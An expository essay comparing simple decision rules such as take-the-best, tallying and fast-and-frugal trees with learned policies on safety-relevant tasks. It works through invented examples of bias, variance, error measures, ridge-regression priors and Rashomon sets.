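# Simple Interpretable Decision Rules Compared with Learned Policies on Safety-Relevant Tasks

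## Simple rules, learned policies and safety-relevant tasks

A simple decision rule, or heuristic, combines a few pieces of information in a simple way to reach a decision and ignores the rest. A learned policy maps situations to actions using many parameters that a computer has fitted to data or found by trial and error. Hospitals, courts, bank regulators and builders of aircraft and automated cars have used or tried one or the other for decisions in which an error can hurt people. Researchers have compared simple rules with more complex statistical methods since the 1970s, and neither type has done better on every task.

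A well-known case comes from emergency medicine. Staff at the University of California, San Diego Medical Center took as many as 19 measurements of each newly admitted heart attack patient, and a doctor then had to judge quickly whether the patient was at high or low risk. Gigerenzer and Todd recount in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics* that the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues reduced this to at most three yes-or-no questions. A patient with a systolic blood pressure below 91 is classified as high risk without further questions. Otherwise, a patient under 62.5 years is classified as low risk. Older patients are classified by whether they have sinus tachycardia, a fast but regular heartbeat. The procedure ignores at least 16 of the 19 measurements and treats a patient of 63 and one of 93 alike, but Gigerenzer and Todd report that it classified patients more accurately than some rather complex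 statistical methods.

### Rules that use few cues

A cue is one piece of information used to predict or decide. The simplest procedure is the single-cue rule, which uses only one cue. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, gives an example from retail, where managers classify a customer as inactive if the customer has bought nothing for nine months.

Take-the-best is a rule for judging which of two options has the higher value on some scale. It first ranks the cues by validity, which Gigerenzer defines as v = C/(C + W), where C is the number of correct inferences from a cue and W is the number of wrong ones. Only pairs in which the cue differs between the options count. Suppose a road authority has records for 70 pairs of junctions. In 50 pairs, only one junction had a speed limit above 50 km/h, and in 40 of those 50, that junction also had more injury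 accidents. The validity of the speed-limit cue is then 40/(40 + 10) = 0.80. Validity is calculated separately for each cue, without accounting for overlap between cues.

The authority now wants to know which of two other junctions, North and South, will have more injury accidents next year. All the figures are invented, and 1 stands for yes.

| Cue | Validity | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury accident in the past year | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
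| Speed limit above 50 km/h | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| No separate turning lane | 0.65 | 0 | 1 |
| Poor street lighting | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |

Gigerenzer and Brighton's *Homo Heuristicus* breaks take-the-best into three building blocks. The search rule is to go through the cues from most to least valid, the stopping rule is to halt at the first cue on which the options differ, and the decision rule is to choose the option with a 1 on that cue. The junctions have the same value for last year's accidents but differ on the speed limit, so the search ends at the second row and the answer is North. The turning lane and the lighting are not used.

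Tallying uses all the cues but not their validities. It counts the 1s for each option and picks the one with the larger total. Here South has 3 and North has 2, so the two rules disagree. Someone still has to choose the cues and know which direction each one counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a study in which the psychologist Robyn Dawes predicted marital happiness by subtracting a couple's rate of fighting from their rate of lovemaking. All twelve unhappy couples fought more often than they made love, but only two of the thirty happy couples did.

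Whether North or South is the better answer depends on how much weight each cue deserves. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, North scores 1.5 and South 1.375, so the weighted sum picks North, as take-the-best does. Gigerenzer calls such weights noncompensatory because each is larger than the sum of all the later ones, so minor cues together can't outweigh a major one. A weighted sum with noncompensatory weights always agrees with take-the-best if the cues are in the same order. With equal weights, minor cues can together outweigh a major one, as they do in the table.

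An integer scoring system falls between weighting all cues equally and fitting a precise weight to each. Each cue is worth a small whole number of points, such as 3 for a high speed limit and 1 for poor lighting, and a total above a threshold triggers the decision. Nurses can add up medical scores of this kind at the bedside.

For sorting single cases, the counterpart of take-the-best is the fast-and-frugal tree, a short list of yes-or-no questions. According to the documentation of FFTrees, a software package for building such trees, each question has exactly two branches, at least one of which ends in a decision. At the last question both do. Four cues or fewer usually suffice. An invented rule for emergency braking has two:

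1. Is there an object in the car's lane less than two seconds ahead at the present speed? If yes, brake. If no, go to question 2.
2. Is a person beside the road moving towards the lane? If yes, brake. If no, keep driving.

The position of the exits matters as much as the questions. In this version, either danger sign is enough to stop the car. If the designer reverses the first exit, so that a "no" means "keep driving" and a "yes" leads to question 2, the car brakes only when both answers are yes. It then brakes unnecessarily less often but misses more real dangers, using the same two cues. In *Heuristics*, Neth and Gigerenzer (2015) list trees that researchers have designed for deciding admission to coronary care, diagnosing depression, reducing civilian casualties at military checkpoints and spotting vulnerable banks.

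### Policies fitted to data or found by trial and error

To build a learned policy, engineers choose the general form of a function, commonly a neural network (layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step between them), and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on some numerical measure. Nobody writes the decision criteria by hand. The function may have thousands or billions of weights. Its input can be raw data, such as every pixel of a camera image, and its output may be a steering angle, an alarm or a dose.

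Imitation learning measures a policy by how closely it agrees with an expert. Engineers record situations and what the expert did in each, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to bring its actions closer to the recorded ones. Engineers can train a driving policy this way without a theory of good driving, as long as they have good drivers to record. But good drivers seldom let a car drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover.

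In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards rather than from examples of the right action. It acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward after each step, perhaps +1 for every second of progress and −1,000 for a collision. Over many trials, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that tended to precede a high total reward. The designer makes the value judgement when setting the rewards. If they set the penalty for a collision too low, the best-scoring policy may be a fast one that sometimes collides.

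Many of the models that people compare with simple rules predict an outcome, such as the probability that a patient will die, but don't choose an action. A hospital turns the prediction into a decision by adding a threshold and a response. The response can then change the outcome. If doctors treat a patient because the model predicted a high risk of death, and the patient recovers, the prediction looks like a false alarm in the records.

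Some simple rules are also used to make inferences, and others to guide actions. Take-the-best only produces a judgement about two options. The gaze heuristic, which Gigerenzer and Brighton describe in baseball players, guides movement. Once the ball is high in the air, the player looks at it, starts running, and adjusts their speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. The player then arrives where the ball comes down without estimating its speed, its spin, the wind or the landing place.

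### Simple, inspectable, hand-written

Gigerenzer and Todd recommend their heuristics partly because each step can be scrutinized, and they contrast them with neural networks whose workings puzzled even their builders. The contrast is fair, but it can mislead readers into thinking that a procedure is readable because it is short or because a person wrote it.

A procedure is inspectable if a person can read and check every step, but it need not be simple. The program that controls a city's traffic lights may contain fifty thousand readable lines written by engineers, yet no single engineer could say from memory what it will do in particular traffic conditions. A decision tree with several thousand branches, written by an algorithm, is also inspectable but too large for anyone to predict from memory.

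Simple rules can be built from data as well as written by hand. Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017), in *FFTrees*, the paper that introduced the package, present algorithms that construct fast-and-frugal trees from data. In their judgement, the resulting trees are simple enough for anyone to understand and use. The software also accepts trees that a user types in. A worked example in FFTrees' *Creating FFTs for heart disease* predicts disease if cholesterol exceeds 350, no disease if the chest pain is not of one particular type or the patient is 35 or younger, and disease for everyone else. Its makers judged the result not too bad and the cholesterol question nearly worthless. A person can find and remove the useless part of a rule this small.

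A simple rule can depend on inputs that are hard to inspect. "Brake if the camera system reports a pedestrian" has one cue and one threshold, but the report may come from a neural network with millions of weights. Neth and Gigerenzer similarly note that the gaze heuristic is easy for a creature that can already track a moving object against a noisy background, but that a robot would need that ability first. With the braking tree, anyone can check what follows from its two answers, but those answers come from sensors and software that may be far harder to check.

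### What makes a task safety-relevant

In a safety-relevant task, some errors do much more harm than others, the worst outcomes are rare, and people need to know how a procedure will behave before they rely on it. Each of these conditions makes the percentage of correct decisions, the most familiar measure of performance, less useful.

In another invented example, 10 of 1,000 hospital patients deteriorate overnight. The table, called a confusion matrix, compares an alarm rule's output with what actually happened.

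| | Deteriorates | Stays stable |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 99 |
| No alarm | 1 | 891 |

The rule correctly classifies 900 of the 1,000 patients, an accuracy of 90%. A useless rule that never raises an alarm correctly classifies 990, an accuracy of 99%. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate show the difference between them. The hit rate is the share of deteriorating patients who set off the alarm, which is 90% for the working rule and zero for the silent one. The false-alarm rate is the share of stable patients who set it off, which is 10% and zero respectively. If one missed patient is as bad as 100 false alarms, the silent rule's errors are as bad as 1,000 false alarms and the working rule's are as bad as 199. The working rule is better whenever a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm. It is still a burden, because only one in twelve of its alarms is genuine.

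Software does not supply the right penalties for errors. In one demonstration in the FFTrees documentation, the settings assign one point to a miss and one to a false alarm, which treats sending a sick patient home as no worse than an unnecessary examination. The hand-written tree in that demonstration had a very high hit rate but cleared few of the healthy patients. Whether that makes it a bad tree depends on the relative severity of the two errors, which the settings leave equal. When people cannot agree on how to weigh one error against another, designers can optimise one measure, such as accuracy, and require only that the others, such as the false-alarm rate, stay within acceptable limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this approach.

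The rate of rare disasters is hard to measure by testing. If a procedure completes 1,000 independent trials without a disaster, the 95% upper confidence bound on its disaster rate is still about 3 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to 3 in a million takes a million trials without a disaster. This is one reason people want to examine a procedure as well as count its failures. The two questions in the braking tree have four possible combinations of answers, and an engineer can check all four before the car leaves the factory. A policy that works directly on camera images has far too many possible inputs to check this way, so engineers have to rely on a sample of tests or on mathematical proofs about limited parts of its behaviour.

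### How researchers test rules and policies

A model that has memorized its data can perform very well on those data and still predict new data poorly. Gigerenzer and Todd imagine a man who records the weather every day for a year and dresses by that record the next year. He wears shorts on April 15 because it was hot on that date the year before, and he is often cold and wet. Cross-validation guards against this mistake. Researchers fit the model on one part of the data, often half, and test it on the rest, generally repeating the process with different divisions. But both parts come from the same collection. At another hospital, or with next year's patients, the model may face distribution shift, a difference between the conditions it was built on and those in which it is used. Researchers can measure the effect of that shift only by testing the model on data from a later period or another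 place.

For models that output a graded risk, the most common summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two patients who deteriorated had risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three who did not had 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of one patient from each group, five are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The silent alarm rule gets 0.5 despite its 99% accuracy, and the working rule gets 0.90. The AUROC doesn't account for the threshold at which staff will act or how serious each kind of error is.

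Policies that act can be tested in an open or a closed loop. An open-loop test compares a policy's outputs with a recording, for instance the steering angles it proposes during a drive with those the human driver chose. The policy's output does not affect the next image, which comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, such as one in a simulator or on a test track, the policy's actions change what happens next. A steering fault that moves a car sideways by 10 centimetres a second looks trivial in each frame of a recording, but after 15 seconds of closed-loop driving the car is 1.5 metres off its line. The gaze heuristic makes sense only in a closed loop, because it works by changing the angle that the player is watching.

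### In which environments does a rule succeed?

Heuristics have a poor reputation in part of psychology. From the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and their collaborators published experiments in which people's judgements broke the rules of logic or probability, and heuristics became the standard explanation for these errors. Even scholars who viewed heuristics more favourably assumed that saving effort reduces accuracy.

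In 1956, Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, considered two animals whose only need is food. If food lies in small, randomly scattered heaps, an animal can manage by running around until it finds one. If food is hidden in patches that certain signs reveal, the animal does better by learning the signs. Simon wrote that environments "possess properties that permit further simplification" of how an organism chooses (quoted in Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, 2021, *Studies in Ecological Rationality*). In 1990 he compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the abilities of the actor as the other. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, conclude that a strategy is rational or irrational only with respect to a particular environment.

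Gigerenzer and Todd named the fit between a rule and its environment "ecological rationality". In keeping with this idea, Gigerenzer and Brighton ask in which environments tallying predicts more accurately than multiple regression, the standard way of fitting weights to cues, rather than whether it is a good method in general. The same question applies when comparing a braking rule with a neural network.

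The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubted that simple rules would work well against opponents, objecting that catching a ball is a different problem from catching a liar. Hertwig and colleagues reply that opponents make the world less predictable, and that simple rules tend to compete well where prediction is hard. The reply is persuasive for a single encounter between strangers, but weaker for a fixed rule that an opponent can study over time, such as a list of forbidden words. Hertwig and colleagues also count the amount of data available, the overlap between cues and the spread of cue weights among the important properties of an environment. Much of the effect of these properties comes through bias and variance, two components of prediction error that a designer can often trade against each other.

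## Why a rule that ignores information can make fewer errors

Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If we drew many samples of 30 days from the same climate and fitted the same type of curve to each, bias would be the gap between the true temperature and the average of the fitted curves. Variance would be the scatter of the curves around that average. Noise is the day-to-day variation that no curve can predict, so it is the minimum error for any method.

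In an invented example, the true mean temperature for a certain date is 20 degrees. A stiff curve, fitted separately to each of three samples, predicts 17.5, 18 and 18.5 degrees. Its average is 2 degrees too low, so its squared bias is 4, and its variance is about 0.2. A flexible curve predicts 15, 20 and 25 degrees, so it has no bias but a variance of about 16.7. A forecaster has one sample and gets one curve, so being right on average across samples does not help much. The stiff curve is the better choice here because its squared bias and variance add up to about 4.2, compared with 16.7 for the flexible curve.

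Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the trade-off by fitting polynomials to random samples of 30 days from London's temperature record for 2000. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, one of degree 2 has a single bend, and each further degree allows one more bend. The higher the degree, the closer the curve came to the 30 points. On days outside the sample, however, the error fell up to degree 4 and then rose.

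The true curve behind London's weather is unknown, so we can't tell how much of that error was bias. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore invented a place whose temperature follows a degree-3 polynomial and drew samples of 30 noisy observations from it. A degree-10 polynomial is unbiased there, because setting its seven highest coefficients to zero gives a degree-3 polynomial. But with only 30 observations, it also fits noise in the sample. A degree-2 polynomial can't match the true curve with any number of observations, yet its average prediction error was lower than the degree-10 polynomial's. The degree-3 polynomial had the lowest error. The example therefore supports leaving out what the data can't reliably estimate, which is a weaker claim than "simpler is better".

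A larger sample reduces variance but not the bias that comes from fitting a curve of the wrong shape. With enough days on record, the degree-10 curve would predict better than the degree-2 curve. Whether a simple rule or a flexible model makes fewer errors can therefore depend on the amount of data, and a result from 30 cases may not hold for 30,000.

The three-part sum applies to squared error. In a yes-or-no decision, an estimate can be far off and still fall on the right side of the threshold, so bias and variance do not combine as simply, but both still matter. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that practically every rival method can reproduce any pattern of answers that take-the-best can produce. Take-the-best therefore has no advantage in bias, so if it predicts better, it must be because its variance is lower.

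### How many examples a cue needs

A rule has low variance if it has few things to estimate. A rule that uses a single cue may only need to estimate the cue's direction, which is whether a higher value points to more accidents or fewer. Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, calculate how quickly a learner learns the direction.

They count only informative examples, meaning pairs in which the options differ both on the cue and on the outcome. Let p be the chance that the cue, read in its true direction, picks the right option. The learner sees n independent examples, adopts the direction that most of them support, and guesses if there is a tie. If K is the number of examples that support the true direction, the probability of learning that direction is

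e1 = P(K > n/2) + ½ · P(K = n/2)

where P(K = k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n. The second term is zero when n is odd. A learner with the right direction then decides a new case correctly with probability p, and a learner with the wrong direction does so with probability 1 − p. The chance of a correct decision on a new case is therefore

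e2 = p · e1 + (1 − p)(1 − e1)

For p = 0.8 and three examples, the learner gets the direction right if all three support it (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two do (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), so the probability of getting it right is e1 = 0.896. The expected accuracy is then e2 = 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 0.738, which is 92% of the cue's maximum accuracy of 0.8. The table adds other sample sizes and a much weaker cue.

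| Informative examples | e1 for p = 0.8 | e2 for p = 0.8 | e1 for p = 0.55 | e2 for p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.550 | 0.505 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.738 | 0.575 | 0.507 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.765 | 0.593 | 0.509 |

The table leaves out even numbers of examples because a second example doesn't improve expected accuracy. Either it agrees with the first, and the learner keeps the same direction, or it disagrees, and the learner has to guess. Şimşek and Buckmann find that a single example already gives expected accuracy of at least 83% of the maximum for any value of p.

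That percentage makes weak cues look easier to learn than they are, because a coin toss, which is right half the time, already reaches 91% of the accuracy attainable with p = 0.55. Three examples give 79% of the possible gain over a coin toss when p is 0.8, but only 15% when p is 0.55. Strong cues are quick to learn, but a designer with a handful of cases has hardly any evidence about the direction of a weak one.

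Take-the-best also needs an order of cues. Suppose two cues have success rates of 0.8 and 0.6, and the learner knows the direction of each. After three examples in which both cues differ between the options, the learner ranks them correctly with a probability of about 0.70. If it then decides by the cue it ranked first, it is right with a probability of 0.74, again 92% of the best possible accuracy. Mistakes in the order are most common when two cues are almost equally good, and in that case they reduce accuracy only slightly.

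A more thorough search has far more to estimate. With k cues, each usable in either direction, there are 2^k · k! possible rules of the take-the-best type, or 384 for four cues and about 3.7 billion for ten. Take-the-best avoids that search by calculating each cue's validity separately and ranking the cues by it.

### When later cues cannot change the answer

Low variance helps little if the rule is badly biased. Whether take-the-best is biased depends on the true weights of the cues. Weights are noncompensatory when each is larger than the sum of those after it, as in 4, 2 and 1. If they are, and the rule has the cues in the right order, it loses nothing by ignoring the later ones. The same holds if a weight only equals that sum, as in 3, 2 and 1, although two options can then have equal weighted sums, and take-the-best still picks the one with the first cue.

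A related condition uses validities instead of weights. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a proof by Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and Laura Martignon that take-the-best is optimal if the cues are conditionally independent, so that each adds separate evidence about the outcome, and if each cue's odds exceed the product of the odds of all later cues. A cue with validity v has odds of v/(1 − v).

The four validities in the invented junction example, 0.85, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.60, correspond to odds of about 5.7, 4, 1.9 and 1.5. The speed limit passes the test because its odds of 4 are greater than 1.9 × 1.5, or about 2.8. If the cues are independent, North is the right answer even though the turning lane and the lighting both point to South. Last year's accidents fail the test because the later odds multiply to about 11, which is greater than 5.7. Take-the-best would choose a junction with only a recent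 accident over one with all three of the other danger signs, although the second is more likely to be the one with more accidents next year.

Take-the-best can be right about a particular pair even when the weights fall less steeply. One option cumulatively dominates another if, as their cue values are added up from the most important cue down, its running total is sometimes ahead and never behind. Without the lighting cue, North's running totals are 1, 2 and 2, and South's are 1, 1 and 2, so North dominates. Its weighted sum then cannot be lower than South's for any positive weights in that order, even nearly equal ones. This is because the difference between the two weighted sums equals North's lead at each cue times the drop in weight to the next cue, added up over all the cues, and none of these terms is negative. Take-the-best also picks the dominating option, because the first cue on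 which the two differ must favour it. With the lighting cue restored, South finishes ahead by 3 to 2, so neither option dominates and the sizes of the weights matter again.

### Two artificial environments

Take-the-best can represent the right answers under these conditions, but a designer with a small sample must still find the right order of cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested how much that matters in two environments they constructed.

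Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a "greedy" variant that orders its cues more carefully. Both put the cue with the highest validity first. The greedy variant then sets aside the pairs which that cue has decided and recalculates the validity of the other cues on the remaining pairs, repeating this after every choice. It therefore accounts for overlap between cues, which take-the-best ignores. Both procedures produce an ordered list of cues, so they can represent the same set of rules. Gigerenzer and Brighton also chose the greedy variant because it performs similarly to neural networks and larger decision trees on tasks of this kind.

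The first environment, called binary, contains one object for every possible combination of cue values. Three cues give eight objects, whose outcomes run from 0 to 7 when the weights are 4, 2 and 1. Take-the-best is unbiased here because the cues are uncorrelated and the weights are noncompensatory, but it still predicted worse than the greedy variant.

The arithmetic for three cues suggests why. Over all pairs of objects, the cues have validities of 1.0, 0.75 and 0.625, so take-the-best must distinguish 0.75 from 0.625 to rank the second cue correctly. The greedy variant first removes the pairs that the first cue decides. Among the remaining pairs, the second cue has a validity of 1.0 and the third 0.75, so the difference the variant must detect is twice as large, although it has fewer pairs to detect it with.

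Take-the-best predicted better in the second environment, which follows a scale devised by psychologist Louis Guttman. With five cues there are five objects. The lowest has only the fifth cue, the next has the fourth and fifth, and so on up to an object with all five. Every cue is right whenever it distinguishes two objects, and the cues overlap heavily.

A sample of three objects shows one way this can happen. Suppose the learner has seen the lowest, middle and highest objects. Take-the-best checks the second cue on all three pairs and finds that it points upwards. The greedy variant may start with the first cue, which decides both pairs involving the highest object. The second cue has the same value for both objects in the remaining pair, so the greedy variant cannot learn its direction. If the learner must later compare the third and fourth objects, which differ only on that cue, take-the-best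 answers correctly and the greedy variant has to guess.

Variance explained nearly all of the difference in both environments, and bias almost none. A proof that take-the-best is unbiased in some environment is therefore a poor guide to whether it will outperform other methods there. The experiment also weakens any general claim for heuristics, since ignoring overlap between cues helped in one environment and hurt in the other. Overlapping cues seem to favour take-the-best. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite simulations and experiments by Anja Dieckmann and Jörg Rieskamp in which, when cues were highly correlated, take-the-best did at least as well as a rule that waits for two cues to agree.

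### When counting is enough

Tallying reduces variance in another way, by leaving out the weights. Gigerenzer and Brighton report three conditions, from early work by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, under which tallying did well against multiple regression.

1. The outcome is only moderately predictable, with an R² of at most 0.5. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the best weighted sum of the cues accounts for.
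2. There are at most ten objects per cue. For the 19 measurements of the San Diego heart patients, that would mean no more than 190 patients.
3. The cues are correlated.

Noisy outcomes, small samples and correlated cues all make weights hard to estimate. Noise obscures the effect of each cue, and it is less likely to average out in a small sample. Correlation makes it hard to separate the effects of two cues. In a regression on two cues with a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each estimated weight is more than five times what it would be if the cues were uncorrelated. Regression may then give one cue a large positive weight and the other a negative one, even though the cues are nearly identical. Tallying gives both the same weight, which is seldom far wrong as long as both directions are right.

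The third condition is less settled than the other two. In a summary table, Gigerenzer and Brighton also cite later work by Hogarth and Natalia Karelaia, which says that tallying suits cues of similar validity and *low* redundancy. The two accounts may differ because tallying is being compared with different methods. Correlated cues hurt regression more than tallying, but they also reduce tallying's advantage over using a single good cue. A designer who wants to know whether correlation favours tallying therefore has to specify the alternative.

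### Heuristics as extreme priors

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that in some cases people would gain nothing from using complex strategies instead of simple rules, even if gathering information and computing took no effort. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) dispute this in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They accept that heuristics can beat ordinary regression, but attribute this to a defect in ordinary regression that a better method can repair without discarding information.

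Their argument starts from ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

X holds the cue values and y the outcomes. The first term measures how badly the weighted sums fit the data, and the second is a penalty on large weights. With θ = 0, this is ordinary regression. As θ rises, the weights move towards zero and depend less on chance patterns in the sample. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior, an assumption about the weights that the analyst makes before seeing the data. This prior is a bell curve centred on zero that narrows as θ rises.

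Parpart and colleagues also assume that the analyst knows the direction of each cue, so they cut off the half of the bell curve with the wrong sign. As they then make the prior infinitely strong, the data lose all influence and every weight shrinks towards zero, but the ratios between the weights approach one. A comparison depends only on which option has the larger total, so weights of 0.001 for every cue lead to the same decisions as weights of 1, and the model becomes tallying in the limit.

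A second model penalises only the part of the estimate that accounts for overlap between cues. When the penalty is infinitely strong, each cue's weight depends on that cue alone and equals 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity, so a cue with a validity of 0.8 has a weight of 0.6. The model is then take-the-best if the choice is based on the cue with the largest weight among those that distinguish the options. Tallying and take-the-best thus each lie at the opposite end of a scale from regression, and models in between give the uncertain information less weight but still use it.

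Parpart and colleagues tested the whole range of models on 20 data sets from earlier contests, and models between the extremes did best on every one. Ordinary regression also beat tallying when both methods were given the cue directions in advance. Part of tallying's earlier success against regression must therefore have come from regression getting cue directions wrong, which is common for weak cues in small samples.

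The mathematical result is secure, but the claim that discarding information is never optimal holds only for a model with a correctly specified prior, and a designer seldom knows which prior that is. Parpart and colleagues varied the strength of the prior and compared accuracy on the test cases, so the peaks in accuracy show what a well-chosen strength can achieve. A designer who must fix the strength beforehand may miss the peak, especially with only ten training comparisons, the smallest sample in the study. Parpart and colleagues also took the directions of the cues from the complete data sets.

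Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust Priors for Regularized Regression*, offer a way to make the choice less risky. They replace the penalty θ‖w‖² with θ‖w − w_prior‖², where w_prior holds weights derived from tallying or take-the-best. A strong penalty then pulls the estimated weights towards those of the heuristic instead of towards zero. On the same 20 data sets, with 50 training pairs each, these models performed well at every strength of the penalty, while ordinary ridge regression deteriorated when the penalty was high. The same held for classifying breast tumours as malignant or benign from nine features. A control prior, made by shuffling the weights from ordinary regression among the cues, was not robust, so the heuristics evidently contribute something that an arbitrary prior does not.

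This counts against the idea that ignoring information is good in itself. When someone can collect all the cues and fit a model with some care, a compromise between heuristic and regression seems the better choice for accuracy. The plain heuristic still has the advantages of needing few cues and being easy to inspect, though how much each matters depends on the setting.

Frugality matters when obtaining cues takes time, costs money or causes pain. A compromise model needs every cue for every decision. In the contests that Gigerenzer and Brighton review, take-the-best required 2.4 cues on average, while tallying required 7.7, as many as regression. A doctor who can stop after the second question may not have to wait for a blood test. In a car whose sensors all report many times a second, stopping early saves very little.

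Heuristics are easier to inspect than neural networks, but their advantage over ridge regression is less clear, because people can also inspect a list of ten decimal weights, though it is less convenient at a bedside. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues add that their fitted models can be read as departures from a familiar heuristic. For example, a hospital could start with a simple count of warning signs and see which signs received more or less weight after the model was fitted to data.

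Making a model easy to understand can also improve its accuracy. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, describes predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City. Her team had trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground cables going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. But power engineers could understand the logistic models, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data and redefine the problem. Rudin credits this feedback with making the predictions more accurate overall, though she gives no figures for the gain. A comparison on a fixed data set would not measure this benefit, because nobody corrects the data during the comparison.

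### Noisy outcomes and the Rashomon set

In a 2001 paper, Leo Breiman, whose team had reduced the 19 heart attack measurements to three questions, concluded that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods. He also observed that very different models often have about the same error, which he called the Rashomon effect. Rudin argues that this effect undermines his conclusion, because a simple model may well be among the many good ones.

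In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) define the Rashomon set as all models of a given type whose error on the data is within a small margin θ of the lowest error achieved. If the best decision tree misclassifies 30% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 31%. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of all possible models of that type that are in the set.

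Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, reason that a large set of good models can contain models with many different useful properties, such as using fewer cues or relying on cues that people trust. Polynomials show how a large set can include a simpler model. If every curve within a certain distance of a good degree-10 polynomial is also good, and that distance is large enough, some of those curves will have a lower degree.

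Semenova and colleagues then argue in four steps that noise in the outcomes leads to such a situation.

1. Noise makes a model's measured error more variable. For a model that is wrong on 10% of cases, the variance of the error on a single case is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance reverses 20% of the outcomes, the model is wrong on 26% of cases and the variance rises to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19.
2. Higher variance widens the possible gap between the error on the training data and the error on new cases. Semenova and colleagues derive a bound on this gap whose main term grows with the square root of the variance. In the example, the increase is almost half.
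3. The analyst notices the gap in cross-validation and switches to simpler models. Semenova and colleagues imitated this step on four data sets by adding noise and letting cross-validation choose the depth of a decision tree. The more noise they added, the shallower the best tree.
4. Among simpler models, a larger share is good. Each extra level of a tree multiplies the number of bad trees faster than the number of good ones. Semenova and colleagues prove this for trees under certain assumptions and found the same pattern in 19 data sets, some with trees and some with linear models.

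The analyst ends up with a relatively simple class that contains many good models, and with so many, there is probably room for an even simpler one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains that models of widely varying complexity can then belong to the same Rashomon set.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, since they have no tight theoretical bounds. In one experiment on 12 data sets, they randomly reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes and found that, on average, the number of good trees rose with the noise. Having more good trees makes it more likely, but not certain, that a simple model performs about as well as a complex one, and finding that model still takes a search.

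The choice of error measure is a more serious worry in safety-relevant tasks. With a margin of 0.01, the silent alarm rule, which is 99% accurate, belongs in the Rashomon set even if the best model is nearly perfect. The set is then large because missed patients barely lower accuracy, which is not reassuring. A hospital that wants to use the argument has to define error in a way that gives missed patients enough weight, and it may find far fewer good models under that definition.

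"Simple" also has a broader meaning in this literature than in the work on heuristics. Rudin includes any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as a decision tree that a computer has optimised as a whole, or an additive model, in which each cue contributes along its own curve. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because he considered only linear models and trees grown one split at a time. She cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac and replied to Breiman in 2001. In his tests, models with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed equally well, and a large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. People can inspect a scorecard with 30 characteristics, but it is hardly a simple rule, so evidence that it can match a neural network does not show that take-the-best would.

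Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems, in which two cases with the same recorded features can have different outcomes. For example, two prisoners with identical files may behave differently after release. Object recognition is her example of a problem without this noise, because the same picture always shows the same objects. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language processing. On this account, a simple rule is more likely to succeed at forecasting which patients will deteriorate than at finding a pedestrian in a camera image.

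### Noise in the cue itself

The arguments for simple rules so far concern noise in the outcomes, or samples too small to determine the weights. An error in the one cue a rule depends on has a different effect. In another invented example, three independent cues each point to the right answer 90% of the time. One rule uses a single cue, and the other takes the majority of all three. The table shows how often each rule is right when there is no added noise, when chance reverses 20% of the outcomes, and when faulty sensors reverse 20% of each cue's readings.

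| | Single cue | Majority of three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.072 |
| 20% of outcomes reversed | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.043 |
| 20% of cue readings reversed | 0.740 | 0.832 | 0.092 |

The single-cue rule drops to 74% in both cases, but its performance relative to the majority rule moves in opposite directions. Random outcomes make every rule less accurate and shrink the differences between them. Sensor errors affect each cue separately, so the majority can outvote one bad reading. This advantage depends on the errors being independent, and voting helps much less if the same fog affects all three sensors.

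Semenova and colleagues prove a theorem about noisy cues in ridge regression. Random errors of equal size in all the training values act like a stronger penalty and raise the Rashomon ratio. The theorem covers only errors spread evenly over every cue during fitting, so it does not apply to a rule whose only sensor starts to fail after the rule is in service.

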